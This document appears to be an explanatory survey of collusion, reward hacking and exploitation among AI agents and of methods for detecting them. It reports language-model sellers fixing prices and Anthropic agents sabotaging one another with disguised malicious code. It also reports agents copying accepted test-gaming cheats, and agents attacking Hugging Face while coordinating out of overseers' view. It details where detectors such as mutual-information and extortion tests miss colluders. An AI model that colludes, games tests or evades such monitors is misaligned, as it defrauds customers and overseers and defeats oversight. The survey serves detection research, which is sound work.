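Economists first studied this in learning algorithms much simpler than language models. In 2020 Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues simulated two competing sellers that used Q-learning, a method that estimates from experience how much each action will earn in the long run. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) recounts that the sellers learned to charge more than the competitive price without communicating. If one cut its price, the other punished it by cutting its own, and both later returned to the high price. Some researchers have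 argued that high prices in such simulations can also arise because the algorithms stop experimenting too early.

Assad and colleagues (2024) studied local markets in Germany with two competing petrol stations. Profit margins rose after both stations had adopted pricing software, but not when only one had. This suggests the increase came from how the programs interacted, since software that simply set better prices should also have raised a lone adopter's margins.

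### Language models as sellers

Most of these studies gave every seller the same algorithm. Lee tested sellers that use different language models, choosing four small, cheap ones: Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-5 nano and a DeepSeek Flash model. Four sellers set prices simultaneously for 200 rounds. They could see one another's recent prices but not send messages, and Lee instructed them to maximise their own long-run profit. Lee ran each of 11 combinations of models 20 times.

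Each unit costs a seller 1.00. If all four sellers choose their best response to the others, the price is 1.33 and each earns about 0.08 a round. If they jointly maximise profit, as a monopolist would, the price is 2.05 and each earns 0.20. But a seller that then cut its price to 1.50 would earn 0.34 and leave its rivals with 0.08, so every seller has a strong reason to undercut.

The table gives averages for the last 50 rounds. On the profit scale, 0 is the competitive result and 1 is the monopoly result. On the customer scale, 1 means that customers do as well as under competition and 0 means that they do as badly as under a monopoly.

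| Sellers | Price | Sellers' profit | Customers' benefit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four Claude | 1.91 | 0.79 | 0.21 |
| Four Gemini | 2.29 | 0.72 | −0.19 |
| Four DeepSeek | 1.51 | 0.24 | 0.76 |
| Four GPT | 2.62 | −0.15 | −0.11 |
| Two Gemini, two Claude | 2.08 | 0.92 | −0.01 |
| Two Gemini, two DeepSeek | 1.82 | 0.73 | 0.32 |
| Two Claude, two DeepSeek | 1.56 | 0.33 | 0.69 |
| One of each | 1.41 | 0.02 | 0.94 |

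Gemini did the most to raise prices. It always opened at 3.00, while Claude always opened at 2.50. Both lowered their prices during the first 30 rounds and then mostly stopped changing them, so markets with Gemini tended to settle at a higher price. DeepSeek sellers scored 0.24 on the profit scale when they competed only with each other, but 0.87 when the other two sellers were Gemini.

Gemini gained less from this than its partners did. In the markets it shared with DeepSeek, Gemini sellers charged 1.85 on average and DeepSeek sellers charged 1.79. At those prices, a DeepSeek seller makes about a quarter more sales than a Gemini seller. DeepSeek earned more in 14 of the 20 runs, Gemini earned more in one, and they tied in five. Claude also earned slightly more than Gemini when they shared a market. An investigator looking for the most profitable seller would therefore tend to find a follower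 and miss the seller that kept the price up.

The sellers may not have been colluding in the same way as the Q-learning algorithms. After round 30, a Gemini seller that had just been undercut lowered its price in the next round only 22% of the time, and a Claude seller only 18%. The high prices seem to have lasted more because the sellers stopped adjusting them than because the threat of retaliation deterred undercutting. Lee also counted how often the models used words such as "cooperate" and "collude" in their notes, but warns that a model's stated reasons may not be its real ones.

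High prices can also hurt customers without benefiting any seller. In four of the 20 all-Gemini runs, the price stayed at 3.00. At that price, only about 7% of potential customers buy, and each seller earns less than half the competitive profit. The GPT sellers kept adjusting to one another, and their prices drifted to between 2.8 and 3.2 in 14 of 20 runs. Neither case is collusion under the payoff definition, because the sellers would have earned more by competing. A detector that uses only prices would flag both cases, while one that uses only profits would wrongly classify them as competition.

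Using different models did not reliably protect customers. Mixed markets averaged 0.31 on the profit scale and single-model markets averaged 0.40, but the difference was not statistically significant. The market with one seller of each model was clearly more competitive than the average single-model market, but the market combining Gemini and Claude was the most profitable of all 11 markets for sellers. Lee used one prompt and the cheapest version of each model, so the ranking of the models may not apply to larger ones.

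### Price fixing in Anthropic's experiment

Sellers that can talk to each other may agree on a price. Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (August 2026) describes a pricing game with three to eight agents that had the same costs and each tried to maximise their own profit. When given a private channel, they began colluding almost immediately. In the first round, one agent told the others that "a price war just burns everyone's margin" and offered to coordinate who would serve which part of the market. By the third round, the agents had agreed on minimum prices.

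Anthropic then removed all direct communication, and the agents matched one another's prices to the penny through a public listings board. Anthropic also calls this collusion, but identical prices are weaker evidence of it than an agreement, because competing sellers with the same costs can arrive at the same price. The published account gives no price levels or profits, so it doesn't show how much customers lost.

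Anthropic suggests that copies of one model collude easily because they tend to make the same decisions. In another of its tests, 18 of 30 agents independently chose the same name for a branch of a software project. This similarity can also hurt the agents. In an iterated prisoner's dilemma with communication, they all defected at the same time and lowered their own rewards. Lee's results show that collusion does not require similarity, since two different models produced the most profitable market.

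Agents can also do serious harm to one another without a coalition. Anthropic gave three copies of a model the same software to rewrite, each in a different programming language, and did not tell them about one another. The agents soon assumed that the others were obstructing them on purpose. They shut down one another's programs, disabled accounts and disguised malicious code as another agent's work. Incompatible instructions caused the conflict, though an observer could easily have mistaken it for a planned attack. Some newer models handled the conflict better, and 98% of the runs with Claude Mythos 5 ended in a truce.

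### Cheating that spreads between agents

One agent's misconduct can also change how the others behave. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments on this with about 20,000 agents. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the grading to get a passing score. Each agent had to solve a programming problem with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. The instructions forbade writing code just to satisfy the tests, and told agents to stop and explain if they could not complete the task. An honest agent could therefore submit correct code that failed, or report the faulty test.

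Most experiments used the model GPT-5.6 Luna. When its agents worked alone, 7% cheated. Vaid then put agents in teams with a shared file containing the code their teammates had submitted in the previous round, labelled "accepted" if it had passed the tests. Among agents that saw an accepted cheat, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work.

Part of the effect came from an explanation of how grading worked. When Vaid told agents working alone that code passing the visible tests would be accepted, 30 of 68 cheated, although they had no teammate to copy. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 team agents with an empty file did. A further experiment varied the number of accepted cheats in the file:

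| Model | No cheats | One cheat | Three cheats |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 44% | 96% | 100% |
| GPT-4.1 | 9% | 86% | 94% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 17% | 58% | 68% |

Claude Opus 5.5 never cheated. It reported the faulty test in all 84 cases in which it saw an accepted cheat.

Vaid considers two explanations. The "accepted" label may act as permission, or the cheat may show the agent a method that works. Both seem to play a part. Adding a line saying that an audit had reversed the acceptance reduced cheating from 96% to 68%, which supports the first explanation. The second is supported by the cheating that remained, since 68% is still far above the rate for agents working alone. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated anyway.

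Vaid built 12 networks of 256 agents to see how far cheating could spread from one agent. Each agent saw its six neighbours' code from the previous round, without labels, and one planted agent cheated every time. The share of agents that cheated rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. Of the agents with a cheating neighbour, 44% cheated, compared with 2% of the others.

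Cheating carried over to a new problem only in some conditions. Agents that had seen an accepted cheat and continued in the same conversation cheated on the next problem 70% of the time, compared with 32% for agents that had started with an empty file. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the difference almost disappeared. In the networks, none of the 3,055 agents cheated on the second problem.

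Warnings from honest agents helped, especially before the system had accepted a cheat. In the networks, warnings kept cheating at 12% after three rounds instead of 30%. In small teams, 20% of agents cheated after a warning when the cheat was unlabeled, compared with 82% when it was labeled "accepted".

This is better described as imitation than collusion. The first cheater gained nothing when others copied it, and the agents did not need to agree on anything. Agents cheated about as often with a message from the cheater recommending its approach (53 of 84) as without one (54 of 84). Even without a partner, 72 of 84 agents repeated a cheat that Vaid presented as their own earlier attempt.

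Whether the agents in Vaid's networks were colluding depends on the definition. They were under the broader one that Rose and colleagues use, which counts watching one another's past actions as communication. That definition helps an operator who wants to know that a group is misbehaving, but it is less useful for deciding what to do. Looking for the leader of a conspiracy would be pointless in these networks, but a prompt warning or a correct test could prevent much of the cheating.

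Imitation and collusion can also occur together. The OpenAI agents that attacked Hugging Face coordinated with one another. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents*, one of them also justified continuing the attack by citing what its peers were doing.

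## Recognising an exploitative agent from its moves

Counting defections is not enough to identify an exploiter, because an agent that defects half the time may be exploiting a cooperative opponent or retaliating against a hostile one. The agent's responses to each outcome of the previous round are more informative. In *Recognising and evaluating the effectiveness of extortion in the Iterated Prisoner's Dilemma*, Knight, Harper and colleagues (2024) use these responses to test for extortion.

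### Measuring extortion from a record of play

The test has four steps:

1. Record both players' moves.
2. For each of the four possible outcomes of a round, calculate how often the agent cooperated in the next round.
3. Find the extortion formula that comes closest to these four numbers.
4. Read off the formula's extortion factor (the ratio of the agent's surplus to its opponent's) and the size of the remaining error.

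The agent may use a much longer memory than one round, since the four numbers only summarise what it did in this match.

Knight and colleagues give an example in which Extort-2, whose true factor is 2, plays 20 rounds against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting. The first 19 rounds each have a following move to count:

| Previous round | Times it occurred | Extort-2 then cooperated | Estimate | True probability |
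|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0.889 |
| Only Extort-2 cooperated | 5 | 1 | 0.2 | 0.5 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | 8 | 3 | 0.375 | 0.333 |
| Both defected | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The four probabilities, from top to bottom, are p₁ to p₄. With Axelrod's payoffs, a strategy is exactly extortionate if p₄ = 0, p₂ + p₃ is less than 1, and p₁ = (2(p₂ + p₃) + 1)/3. Given the estimates for p₂ and p₃, p₁ would have to be 0.717, but its estimate is 1. An exact test would therefore miss Extort-2, which is extortionate by design, so Knight and colleagues instead measure the distance to the nearest extortion formula.

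An extortioner's expected change in cooperation from one round to the next is α times its own surplus plus β times the opponent's. After mutual cooperation, for example, both surpluses are 2 and the change is p₁ − 1. The estimates give three equations to satisfy as closely as possible (the fourth is simply 0 = 0):

2α + 2β = 0
−α + 4β = −0.8
4α − β = 0.375

No pair of values solves all three equations. The pair with the smallest sum of squared errors (SSE) is α = 0.08 and β = −0.155. The extortion factor is −β/α, or about 1.94, which is close to the true value of 2. With these coefficients, the left-hand sides are −0.15, −0.70 and 0.475. They differ from the right-hand sides by 0.15, 0.10 and 0.10, so the SSE is 0.0425.

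An agent is suspicious if its error is low and its factor is above 1. (Knight and colleagues' 2019 preprint prints the condition on the factor the wrong way round.) Applying the same formulas to some familiar strategies shows why the test needs both numbers:

| Strategy | p₁, p₂, p₃, p₄ | Factor | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extort-2 | 8/9, 1/2, 1/3, 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Tit-for-tat | 1, 0, 1, 0 | 1 | 0 |
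| Always defect | 0, 0, 0, 0 | −2.89 | 0.059 |
| Win-stay lose-shift | 1, 0, 0, 1 | 16 | 1.235 |
| Always cooperate | 1, 1, 1, 1 | 0.06 | 1.235 |

Win-stay lose-shift has a very high factor, but its error is so large that the factor means little. Always defect has a small error but a negative factor, so the test does not flag it, even though it takes more from an unconditional cooperator than Extort-2 does. The test detects extortion and similar behaviour, so an overseer needs another check for plain defection.

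### The 204-strategy tournament

Knight and colleagues applied the test to a tournament of 204 strategies. It recovered the factors of the known extortioners almost exactly, with 1.998 for Extort-2 and 10.007 for a strategy whose true factor is 10. Some of the results were:

| Rank by score | Strategy | Points per round | Matches won | Rounds of mutual defection | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
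| 1 | EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 | 2.944 | 23% | 9% | 1.057 |
| 69 | Tit-for-tat | 2.638 | 0% | 16% | 0.773 |
| 200 | Extort-2 | 1.821 | 85% | 65% | 0.019 |
| 203 | Always defect | 1.808 | 93% | 80% | 0.059 |

The extortioners outscored most of their opponents but finished near the bottom because many of their matches ended in mutual defection. The top-ranked strategies had been trained to maximise their score. They had high errors against one another, where they mostly cooperated, and lower errors against weak strategies. Knight and colleagues conclude that the best players extort only opponents that let them. An overseer who averaged the error over all of an agent's matches would miss this selective exploitation, so overseers should test each pair of agents separately.

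Some of those low errors may reflect retaliation, though. Against the very lowest scorers, the top strategies often ended up in mutual defection, which gives an error of about 0.059 no matter which player defected first.

### How the test goes wrong

The test can fail when the victim is most compliant. If Extort-2 plays an opponent that always cooperates, the opponent never defects, so the match provides no estimate of p₂ or p₄. Knight and colleagues fill such gaps with the agent's overall cooperation rate, which is 3/4 in this match. The four numbers become 8/9, 3/4, 1/3 and 3/4, giving a factor of 1.22 with an error of 0.577. Extort-2 looks fairly innocent, although it earns 3.5 points a round and its victim 2.25. Knight and colleagues suggest measuring strategies in a noisy environment, where accidental moves lead to more of the possible outcomes. The victim could also produce more of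 them by defecting occasionally.

Short matches also make the factor unreliable. In the 20-round example, Extort-2 cooperated after three of the eight rounds in which only its opponent had cooperated. With the other estimates unchanged, cooperating after one more of those rounds would have lowered the factor from 1.94 to 1.51, and cooperating after one fewer would have raised it to 2.72. The number of rounds needed depends on both players. Knight and colleagues found that about ten were enough to rule out extortion by EvolvedLookerUp2_2_2 against either of two opponents, but that some other pairings needed far more.

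Noise can make a fair player look like a mild extortioner. Suppose a tit-for-tat player fails to cooperate in one out of ten rounds in which it means to. Its four probabilities are 0.9, 0, 0.9 and 0, which give a factor of 1.24 and an error of only 0.0006. Joss, a strategy that copies tit-for-tat but sometimes defects deliberately, can have the same probabilities, so no test that uses only moves can tell the two apart. An operator that expects errors should therefore require a factor well above 1 before treating an agent as an extortioner.

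A retaliator can look just like an aggressor. When tit-for-tat plays against always-defect, both players get a factor of about −2.9 and an error of about 0.06. Only the opening round shows who defected first, and the four probabilities barely reflect that round. The unforgiving grim trigger is even more misleading. Against an opponent that alternates between cooperating and defecting, its probabilities are 1, 0, 0 and 0, which give a factor of 16 and an error of 0.235.

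Changing the error threshold can't solve all of these problems. Extort-2 had an error of 0.577 against the fully compliant victim, so a threshold high enough to catch it there would also flag grim trigger for punishing a defection.

### Weighing candidate strategies by Bayes' rule

An observer can also list strategies the agent might be using and check which one best predicts its moves. Albrecht, Crandall and Ramamoorthy (2015), in *Belief and Truth in Hypothesised Behaviours*, call each candidate a type. The observer gives every type a starting probability, multiplies it by the probability that the type would have made each observed move, and rescales the results so they add up to 1. Unlike the extortion test, this method needs data only from situations that actually occurred.

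Suppose the agent in the 20-round example is either Extort-2 or a tit-for-tat player that makes the wrong move 10% of the time. Each move changes the odds in favour of Extort-2:

| Previous round | Next move | Chance under Extort-2 | Chance under erring tit-for-tat | Odds multiplied by | Times in the record |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperated | Cooperate | 0.89 | 0.9 | 0.99 | 2 |
| Only the agent cooperated | Cooperate | 0.50 | 0.1 | 5.00 | 1 |
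| Only the agent cooperated | Defect | 0.50 | 0.9 | 0.56 | 4 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | Cooperate | 0.33 | 0.9 | 0.37 | 3 |
| Only the opponent cooperated | Defect | 0.67 | 0.1 | 6.67 | 5 |
| Both defected | Defect | 1.00 | 0.9 | 1.11 | 4 |

Multiplying the factors for all 19 moves gives 474. If the observer started out thinking the two types equally likely, the probability of Extort-2 is now 99.8%. Nearly all of the evidence comes from the five times the agent defected again after exploiting its opponent's cooperation. A reciprocator would rarely do this, but it would respond to being exploited much as an extortioner would. The odds are still about even after seven rounds but reach 41 to 1 after ten.

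The starting probabilities matter when exploiters are rare. If only one agent in 100 is an extortioner, the same record gives an 83% probability that the agent is one, so about one in six agents flagged on equally strong evidence would be innocent.

An observer can also wrongly rule out a type if its model of that type allows no errors. Extort-2 never cooperates after mutual defection, so if an Extort-2 agent did so once by accident, the type's probability would fall to zero and no later evidence could raise it. Giving every type a small chance of making any move avoids this. Agents that switch between types cause a similar problem. Albrecht and colleagues describe an agent that is randomly assigned one of two types each round, one that always plays A and one that always plays B. Once the agent has made both moves, the observer has ruled out both types.

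If the true type is on the list, has a positive starting probability and never changes, the observer's predictions eventually become correct, but the observer may never identify the type. In another example from Albrecht and colleagues, an agent cooperates until its opponent defects, and then, with a fixed probability, defects forever. The observer doesn't know whether that probability is 10% or 50%. If the agent starts defecting after its opponent's first defection, the 50% type becomes five times as likely as the 10% type, and the odds stay there because both types now make the same moves.

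### When the true strategy is not on the list

Bayes' rule compares the candidates only with one another. An agent that chooses every move by coin flip would eventually cooperate after mutual defection. In the example above, that would rule out Extort-2 and leave the observer wrongly certain that the agent was an erring tit-for-tat player.

Albrecht and Ramamoorthy (2019), in *Are You Doing What I Think You Are Doing?*, separately check whether a single candidate is plausible. Their algorithm simulates the moves the candidate would have made in the same situations and scores how well the simulated and the observed moves fit the candidate's predictions. It rejects the candidate if the observed moves fit unusually badly. In tests on agents that ignored their opponents and moved at random with changing probabilities, the best versions of the algorithm were right nearly 100% of the time.

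The check was less reliable with agents that adapt to their opponents. It usually accepted correct candidates, but it often failed to reject wrong ones, because the observer's own play never led to a situation where the candidate and the real agent would have acted differently. Making the observer play randomly improved the results considerably. An observer that is also a player may therefore have to risk some points on unusual moves to find out what kind of agent it is facing.

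A more flexible method estimates how likely the opponent is to cooperate instead of choosing its strategy from a list. The Bayesian player in *Inferring to C or not to C* (2023) estimates this probability separately after a cooperation and after a defection, and *Bayesian tit-for-tat fosters cooperation in evolutionary stochastic games* (2025) extends this to games whose conditions change. But two probabilities are too few to describe an extortioner, because its choice also depends on its own last move. After its opponent cooperates, Extort-2 cooperates with probability 8/9 if it also cooperated, but only 1/3 if it defected.

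Language-model agents often don't follow any simple strategy. Han, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages*, had five models play ten-round games against copies of themselves. They compared 20,000 records of play with four simple strategies: always cooperate, always defect, tit-for-tat and win-stay lose-shift. Most records matched none of the four exactly, and others matched several. For example, ten rounds of mutual cooperation fit all of them except always defect.

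Han and colleagues used a classifier trained on simulated play where exact comparison left the answer open. It identified 98.5% of simulated strategies correctly, or 93.6% with added noise. But 94.6% of the language-model records labelled tit-for-tat matched none of the four strategies exactly, so the label was only the closest guess. High accuracy on simulated strategies shows little about accuracy on agents that do not use them. An earlier study, *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues, 2025), used only high-confidence labels and set the other cases aside for further analysis. This removes some weak guesses, but a classifier can still give a wrong label with high confidence when it has never seen the strategy.

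An agent's behaviour in one game may also be a poor guide to its behaviour in another. Han and colleagues multiplied all payoffs by the same number, which leaves the incentives unchanged. Across ten such scales, Grok 4.20's cooperation rate ranged from 27% to 91%. An operator that had measured the model's normal behaviour at only one scale could easily mistake a shift caused by different units for exploitation.

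### Ranking many agents when their goals are unknown

All of these methods require a known game with known moves. On a large platform, an overseer may see only what the agents report, without knowing how much each agent exaggerates or what it stands to lose by doing so. *Who's Gaming the System?* (Chang, Warrenburg and colleagues, 2024) addresses this problem by ranking agents by how willing they are to game a rule.

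Their main example is health insurance in the United States, where the government pays insurers more for customers with more diagnoses. An insurer can therefore earn more by reporting diagnoses that its customers do not have. Chang and colleagues assume that it chooses the reported rate d that maximises

R(d) − λc(d − d\*),

where d\* is the true rate, R is the payment and c is the cost of exaggerating, which includes the risk of a penalty. The number λ measures how strongly this cost deters the insurer, so the worst offenders have the lowest λ.

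Suppose that the payment equals the reported rate and the cost is the square of the exaggeration. The best choice is then to exaggerate by 1/(2λ). In an example from Chang and colleagues, one insurer has healthier customers but games the system more:

| | λ | True rate | Reported rate | Lowest λ consistent with the report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Insurer A | 10 | 5% | 10% | 5 |
| Insurer B | 30 | 12% | 13.7% | 3.7 |

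The overseer sees only the reported rates. If none of insurer A's customers had the condition, the whole 10% would be exaggeration and λ would be 5. If all the reports were true, λ would be infinite. Every value in between is possible, so the data give just a lower bound on λ. Ranking the insurers by their reported rates or by these bounds would wrongly make B look like the worse offender.

The overseer can still rank the two insurers by comparing what each would report about the same customers. With B's customers, A would report a rate of 17%, compared with B's 13.7%. The true rate is the same for both, so the higher report must come from the insurer with the lower λ. The gap of 3.3 percentage points shows which insurer games more but not how much either one games, because λ values of 12 and 60 would produce the same gap as 10 and 30. A ranking also puts someone first even if the differences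 are tiny or every agent is gaming heavily.

No customer has both insurers at once, so the overseer has to estimate the missing reports. Chang and colleagues treat each agent like a treatment in a medical study, with its report as the outcome. They train a model to predict the report from the customer's characteristics and the insurer. They then switch the insurer in the model and compare the average predictions for the same customers. They repeat this for each pair of agents to produce the ranking.

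The ranking depends on several assumptions:

- All agents face the same payment rule and the same basic cost of exaggerating, apart from the factor λ.
- Higher reports always pay more, but the extra payment does not grow as the reports rise, while each further exaggeration costs more than the last.
- The data include every characteristic that affects both which agent handles a case and what it reports.
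- Any agent could have handled any kind of case.
- Once the cases are comparable, gaming explains all remaining differences in the reports.

The last assumption is especially doubtful for insurers, since an insurer that arranges better medical care may find more real illnesses. The third and fourth assumptions are safer for an operator of software agents, because it can assign tasks to agents at random. Even then, an agent that is better at finding real problems could look like one that invents them.

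Chang and colleagues tested the method on simulated data with 20 agents. When the agents served very different populations, auditing the top seven in the ranking caught 86% of the five worst offenders on average, while an anomaly detector caught 52%. With the largest differences between populations, ranking agents by their payments alone did worse than choosing them at random, because the agents that gamed most had the healthiest customers. When the populations were the same, the ranking method did no better than the anomaly detector. All the simulations satisfied the method's assumptions about the data.

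The evidence from real data is much weaker. Chang and colleagues used records from 37,893 people in Medicare, the US public insurance programme for older people, and treated each state as an agent. States that ranked as more prone to gaming tended to have more for-profit healthcare providers, which researchers already suspected of exaggerating diagnoses. But Chang and colleagues compared the ranking with 104 state statistics, and the strongest positive correlation they report was only 0.29 (p = 0.036). With that many comparisons, chance alone should produce a few results this strong.

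## Finding a colluding group from its actions and their results

The extortion test examines one agent against one opponent, so it can miss colluders, who treat each other differently from everyone else. To find them, an observer has to compare how an agent treats several others. The choice of method depends on what the observer can see and control. For example, a poker site can see every card, a regulator may see only prices, and a platform that sets the rules can run experiments on its users.

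### Collusion tables

Poker sites usually search for known suspicious patterns and leave the rest to human experts (Mazrooei, 2012, *Collusion Detection in Sequential Games*). This search can miss new forms of collusion. Mazrooei and colleagues instead measure how each player's decisions change every player's expected winnings.

This requires a full record of each hand, including the private cards, and a value function. The value function estimates how much each seat will win from any point in the hand if everyone plays the rest of it by the same reference strategy. Suppose a player expects to win 4 chips, and then 10 after another player's raise drives out a rival. The method credits the raiser with an effect of +6 on that player. When a new card changes the expectations, the credit goes to chance. Adding up these changes over a hand gives a collusion table:

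| Effect on | A's decisions | B's decisions | C's decisions | Chance | Won or lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3 | +13 | +1 | −20 | −9 |
| B | +8 | −6 | +2 | −25 | −21 |
| C | −5 | −7 | −3 | +45 | +30 |

(The published table gives C's effect on A as +2, but the totals add up only with +1.)

A and B each made decisions that helped the other and hurt C. They still lost 30 chips to C because C had good cards, so the result alone gives no reason to suspect them. Mazrooei and colleagues compute two scores for each pair of players from how their decisions affect each other and the rest of the table.

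The total impact score adds up each player's effects on themselves and on their partner. For A and B, this is −3 + 13 + 8 − 6 = +12. Since poker only moves chips between players, this is also exactly how much C lost because of their decisions.

The marginal impact score compares how each member affects its partner with how it affects the other players on average. A's effect was +8 on B and −5 on C, a difference of 13. B's effect was +13 on A and −7 on C, a difference of 20. The score is therefore +33. Both scores are negative for the other two pairs:

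| Pair | Total impact | Marginal impact |
|---|---|---|
| A and B | +12 | +33 |
| A and C | −10 | −14 |
| B and C | −14 | −19 |

### Detecting colluders in poker

Mazrooei and colleagues knew of no suitable records of human games with known colluders, so they created 14 poker programs. The programs played a three-player version of Texas hold'em with two betting rounds instead of four, using strategies produced by an algorithm that improves by playing against itself. To make two programs collude, they added 90% of each program's winnings to its partner's payoff during training.

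There were seven types of player, each in a strong and a weak version. Every possible trio played a million hands. The table gives average winnings per hand, in thousandths of a big blind (a forced bet at the start of the hand):

| Type | Strategy | Strong version | Weak version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colluder A | Colludes if B is at the table, otherwise plays normally | 36.6 | −11.5 |
| Colluder B | Colludes if A is at the table, otherwise plays normally | 36.1 | −11.9 |
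| Informed defender | Plays defensively against a colluding pair, otherwise normally | 32.4 | −14.7 |
| Ordinary player | Always plays normally | 32.1 | −14.8 |
| Always defensive | Plays as if the other two were colluding | 20.1 | −16.9 |
| Accidental colluder (left) | Always favours the player on its left | 3.5 | −28.7 |
| Accidental colluder (right) | Always favours the player on its right | −10.7 | −51.8 |

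Winnings are a poor way to identify colluders. The strong colluders earned only about 4 more than an honest player of the same skill, and the weak colluders lost money.

In the same table, a strong player that suspected everyone and always defended itself earned 12 less per hand than an ordinary one. Knowing exactly when to defend added only 0.4, but just two of the 78 pairs of opponents a player could face were colluding. If the whole gain came from those two matches, defending added about 14 per hand in each.

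To test detection, Mazrooei and colleagues scored all 91 pairs of players, averaging over the matches with different third players. They used two value functions, one based on the strong ordinary player and one on a medium-strength strategy that none of the players used. The scores, with each pair's rank in brackets, were:

| Pair | Total impact, strong reference | Marginal impact, strong reference | Total impact, medium reference | Marginal impact, medium reference |
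|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong colluders | 100.6 (1) | 109.2 (2) | 89.0 (1) | 110.7 (2) |
| Weak colluders | 38.6 (2) | 45.4 (3) | 30.6 (4) | 41.7 (3) |
| Accidental: strong right, weak right | 37.5 (3) | 119.6 (1) | 34.8 (3) | 123.8 (1) |
| Accidental: strong left, strong right | 34.9 (4) | 22.0 (4) | 36.6 (2) | 35.3 (4) |
| Highest-scoring other pair | 9.2 (5) | 5.4 (5) | 13.3 (5) | 14.0 (5) |

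An operator that investigated the top four pairs would have caught both colluding pairs and wrongly suspected two others. The scores can't reliably separate real colluders from accidental ones. With the strong reference, the weak colluders' total impact was only 1.1 above that of an accidental pair, and the margin of error was about 15. An investigator could tell them apart by watching the suspects at other tables, because accidental colluders favour whoever sits next to them, while real colluders play normally when their partner is absent.

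The same four pairs ranked highest when Mazrooei and colleagues used only 100,000 hands from each match. They note that professional online players often play more than 400,000 hands a year. This comparison is too optimistic, because each pair's score combines matches with 12 different third players, for a total of at least 1.2 million hands. The margin of error should also grow from 15 to about 47 with a tenth of the data. The strong colluders' total impact of 87.7 is still well above that margin, but the weak colluders' 31.4 is below it, so their high rank may have been partly luck.

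### Statistical dependence between actions

An observer without a value function can check whether two agents' actions are related. *Information theoretic approach to detect collusion in multi-agent games* (Bonjour, Aggarwal and Bhargava, 2022) does this with mutual information, which measures how much one agent's action reveals about the other's. The paper reports that this measure detected different degrees of collusion in repeated rock-paper-scissors, and it extends the method to poker.

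If p(x, y) is the probability that the first agent does x while the second does y, the mutual information in bits is

Σ p(x, y) log₂ [p(x, y) / (p(x) p(y))],

where the sum runs over all combinations of actions. Suppose two rock-paper-scissors players choose independently and at random. Every combination is then exactly as likely as the separate probabilities imply, and the mutual information is 0. If they have arranged always to make the same random choice, it is log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits. If they follow the arrangement in half the rounds and choose independently in the others, it is 1/3 of a bit.

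Two agents' actions can also be related because both respond to the same thing. Suppose two shops have the same supplier, whose prices are high on half of all days and low on the rest. Each shop independently charges a high price on 90% of the days when the supplier's prices are high, and a low price on 90% of the other days. The shops' prices have a mutual information of 0.32 bits, almost the same as for the part-time colluders in rock-paper-scissors. If the observer analyzes the days with high and low supplier prices separately, the mutual information falls to zero.

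This correction works only for shared causes the observer knows about. With language-model agents, one shared cause may be that they are copies of the same model. A suitable baseline would therefore be copies of that model doing the same task without any contact with each other.

Mutual information can also miss collusion. If two sellers agree on a price and never change it, neither price reveals anything new about the other, so the mutual information is zero. The Gemini and Claude sellers in Lee's experiment came close to this, as they mostly stopped adjusting their high prices.

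Short records cause false alarms because random choices are rarely perfectly balanced. Over 30 rounds of rock-paper-scissors, two independent players would have an estimated mutual information of about 0.1 bits on average. An observer can allow for this by shuffling one player's moves many times and checking how often the shuffled record gives a value as high as the real one.

In online team games, players on opposing teams should not help each other, so such help can be a sign of collusion. In *Collusion Detection in Team-Based Multiplayer Games*, Greige, De Mesentier Silva and colleagues (2022) combined data on opposing players' social ties and their behaviour in matches, then used an algorithm to pick out unusual pairs. They applied it to two real datasets, each with more than 170,000 players. An unusual pair may just be friends who behave oddly, so the game's designers review the cases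 before deciding what to do.

### A misleading test of real agents

In 2026, thousands of agents that identified themselves as OpenAI models used a small German wiki as a message board. They made about 18,000 posts in six weeks, many of them to share answers to research tasks. *Quantifying Collusion Among Autonomous LLM Agents* (Murtuza, 2026) tested whether the timing of their edits revealed this cooperation.

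The test counted how often two different agents edited the same page within 24 hours. Murtuza then shuffled the agents' names among the edits to see how often this would happen by chance. The first attempt gave a p-value of about 0.0005, but this was wrong because Murtuza had removed all pairs of edits by the same agent before shuffling the names. All 2,286,667 remaining pairs were by different agents, so the real count was already the highest possible. Shuffling could only lower it, so the result would have looked significant however the agents had behaved.

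With all pairs included, the result was the opposite. Different agents had made 24,052 of the 27,162 pairs (89%), significantly fewer than expected by chance. The agents often made several edits in a row to the same page, which outweighed any sign of cooperation. Yet they were clearly cooperating, because 32% of all edits contained the kind of language they used to pass on information.

Murtuza left out eight busy pages, including the wiki's front page, because almost every visitor edits such pages. Including them would have raised the number of pairs to 556,513 and the share by different agents to 95%. A page that everyone visits is another shared cause, and it can produce most of the pairs even if the visitors ignore each other.

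### Games that reveal who is working together

An operator that sets the rules can give colluders a reason to behave differently from everyone else. In *Deviate or Not* (Xu, Feng and Fang, 2024), the operator tests whether agents 1 and 2 are partners by letting agent 2 give up 1 point so that agent 1 receives 2. A selfish agent refuses, but an agent that shares winnings with agent 1 accepts because the pair gains 1 point overall.

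The operator can combine many of these choices in one game and needs to see only whether each agent makes any gifts. Suppose there are four agents, where agents 1 and 4 secretly form one coalition and agents 2 and 3 form another.

1. In the first round, each agent can give to any agent with a lower number. Agents 3 and 4 make gifts, but agent 2 does not. The operator now knows that agents 3 and 4 each have a partner with a lower number.
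2. In the second round, agents 3 and 4 can give only to agent 1. Agent 4 makes a gift, so its partner is agent 1. Agent 3 does not, so its partner must be agent 2.

Each round roughly halves every agent's list of possible partners, so the method needs at most about log₂ n + 2 rounds for n agents, or 12 rounds for 1,000 agents. Xu and colleagues prove that no method can do much better when each agent gives one yes-or-no answer per round.

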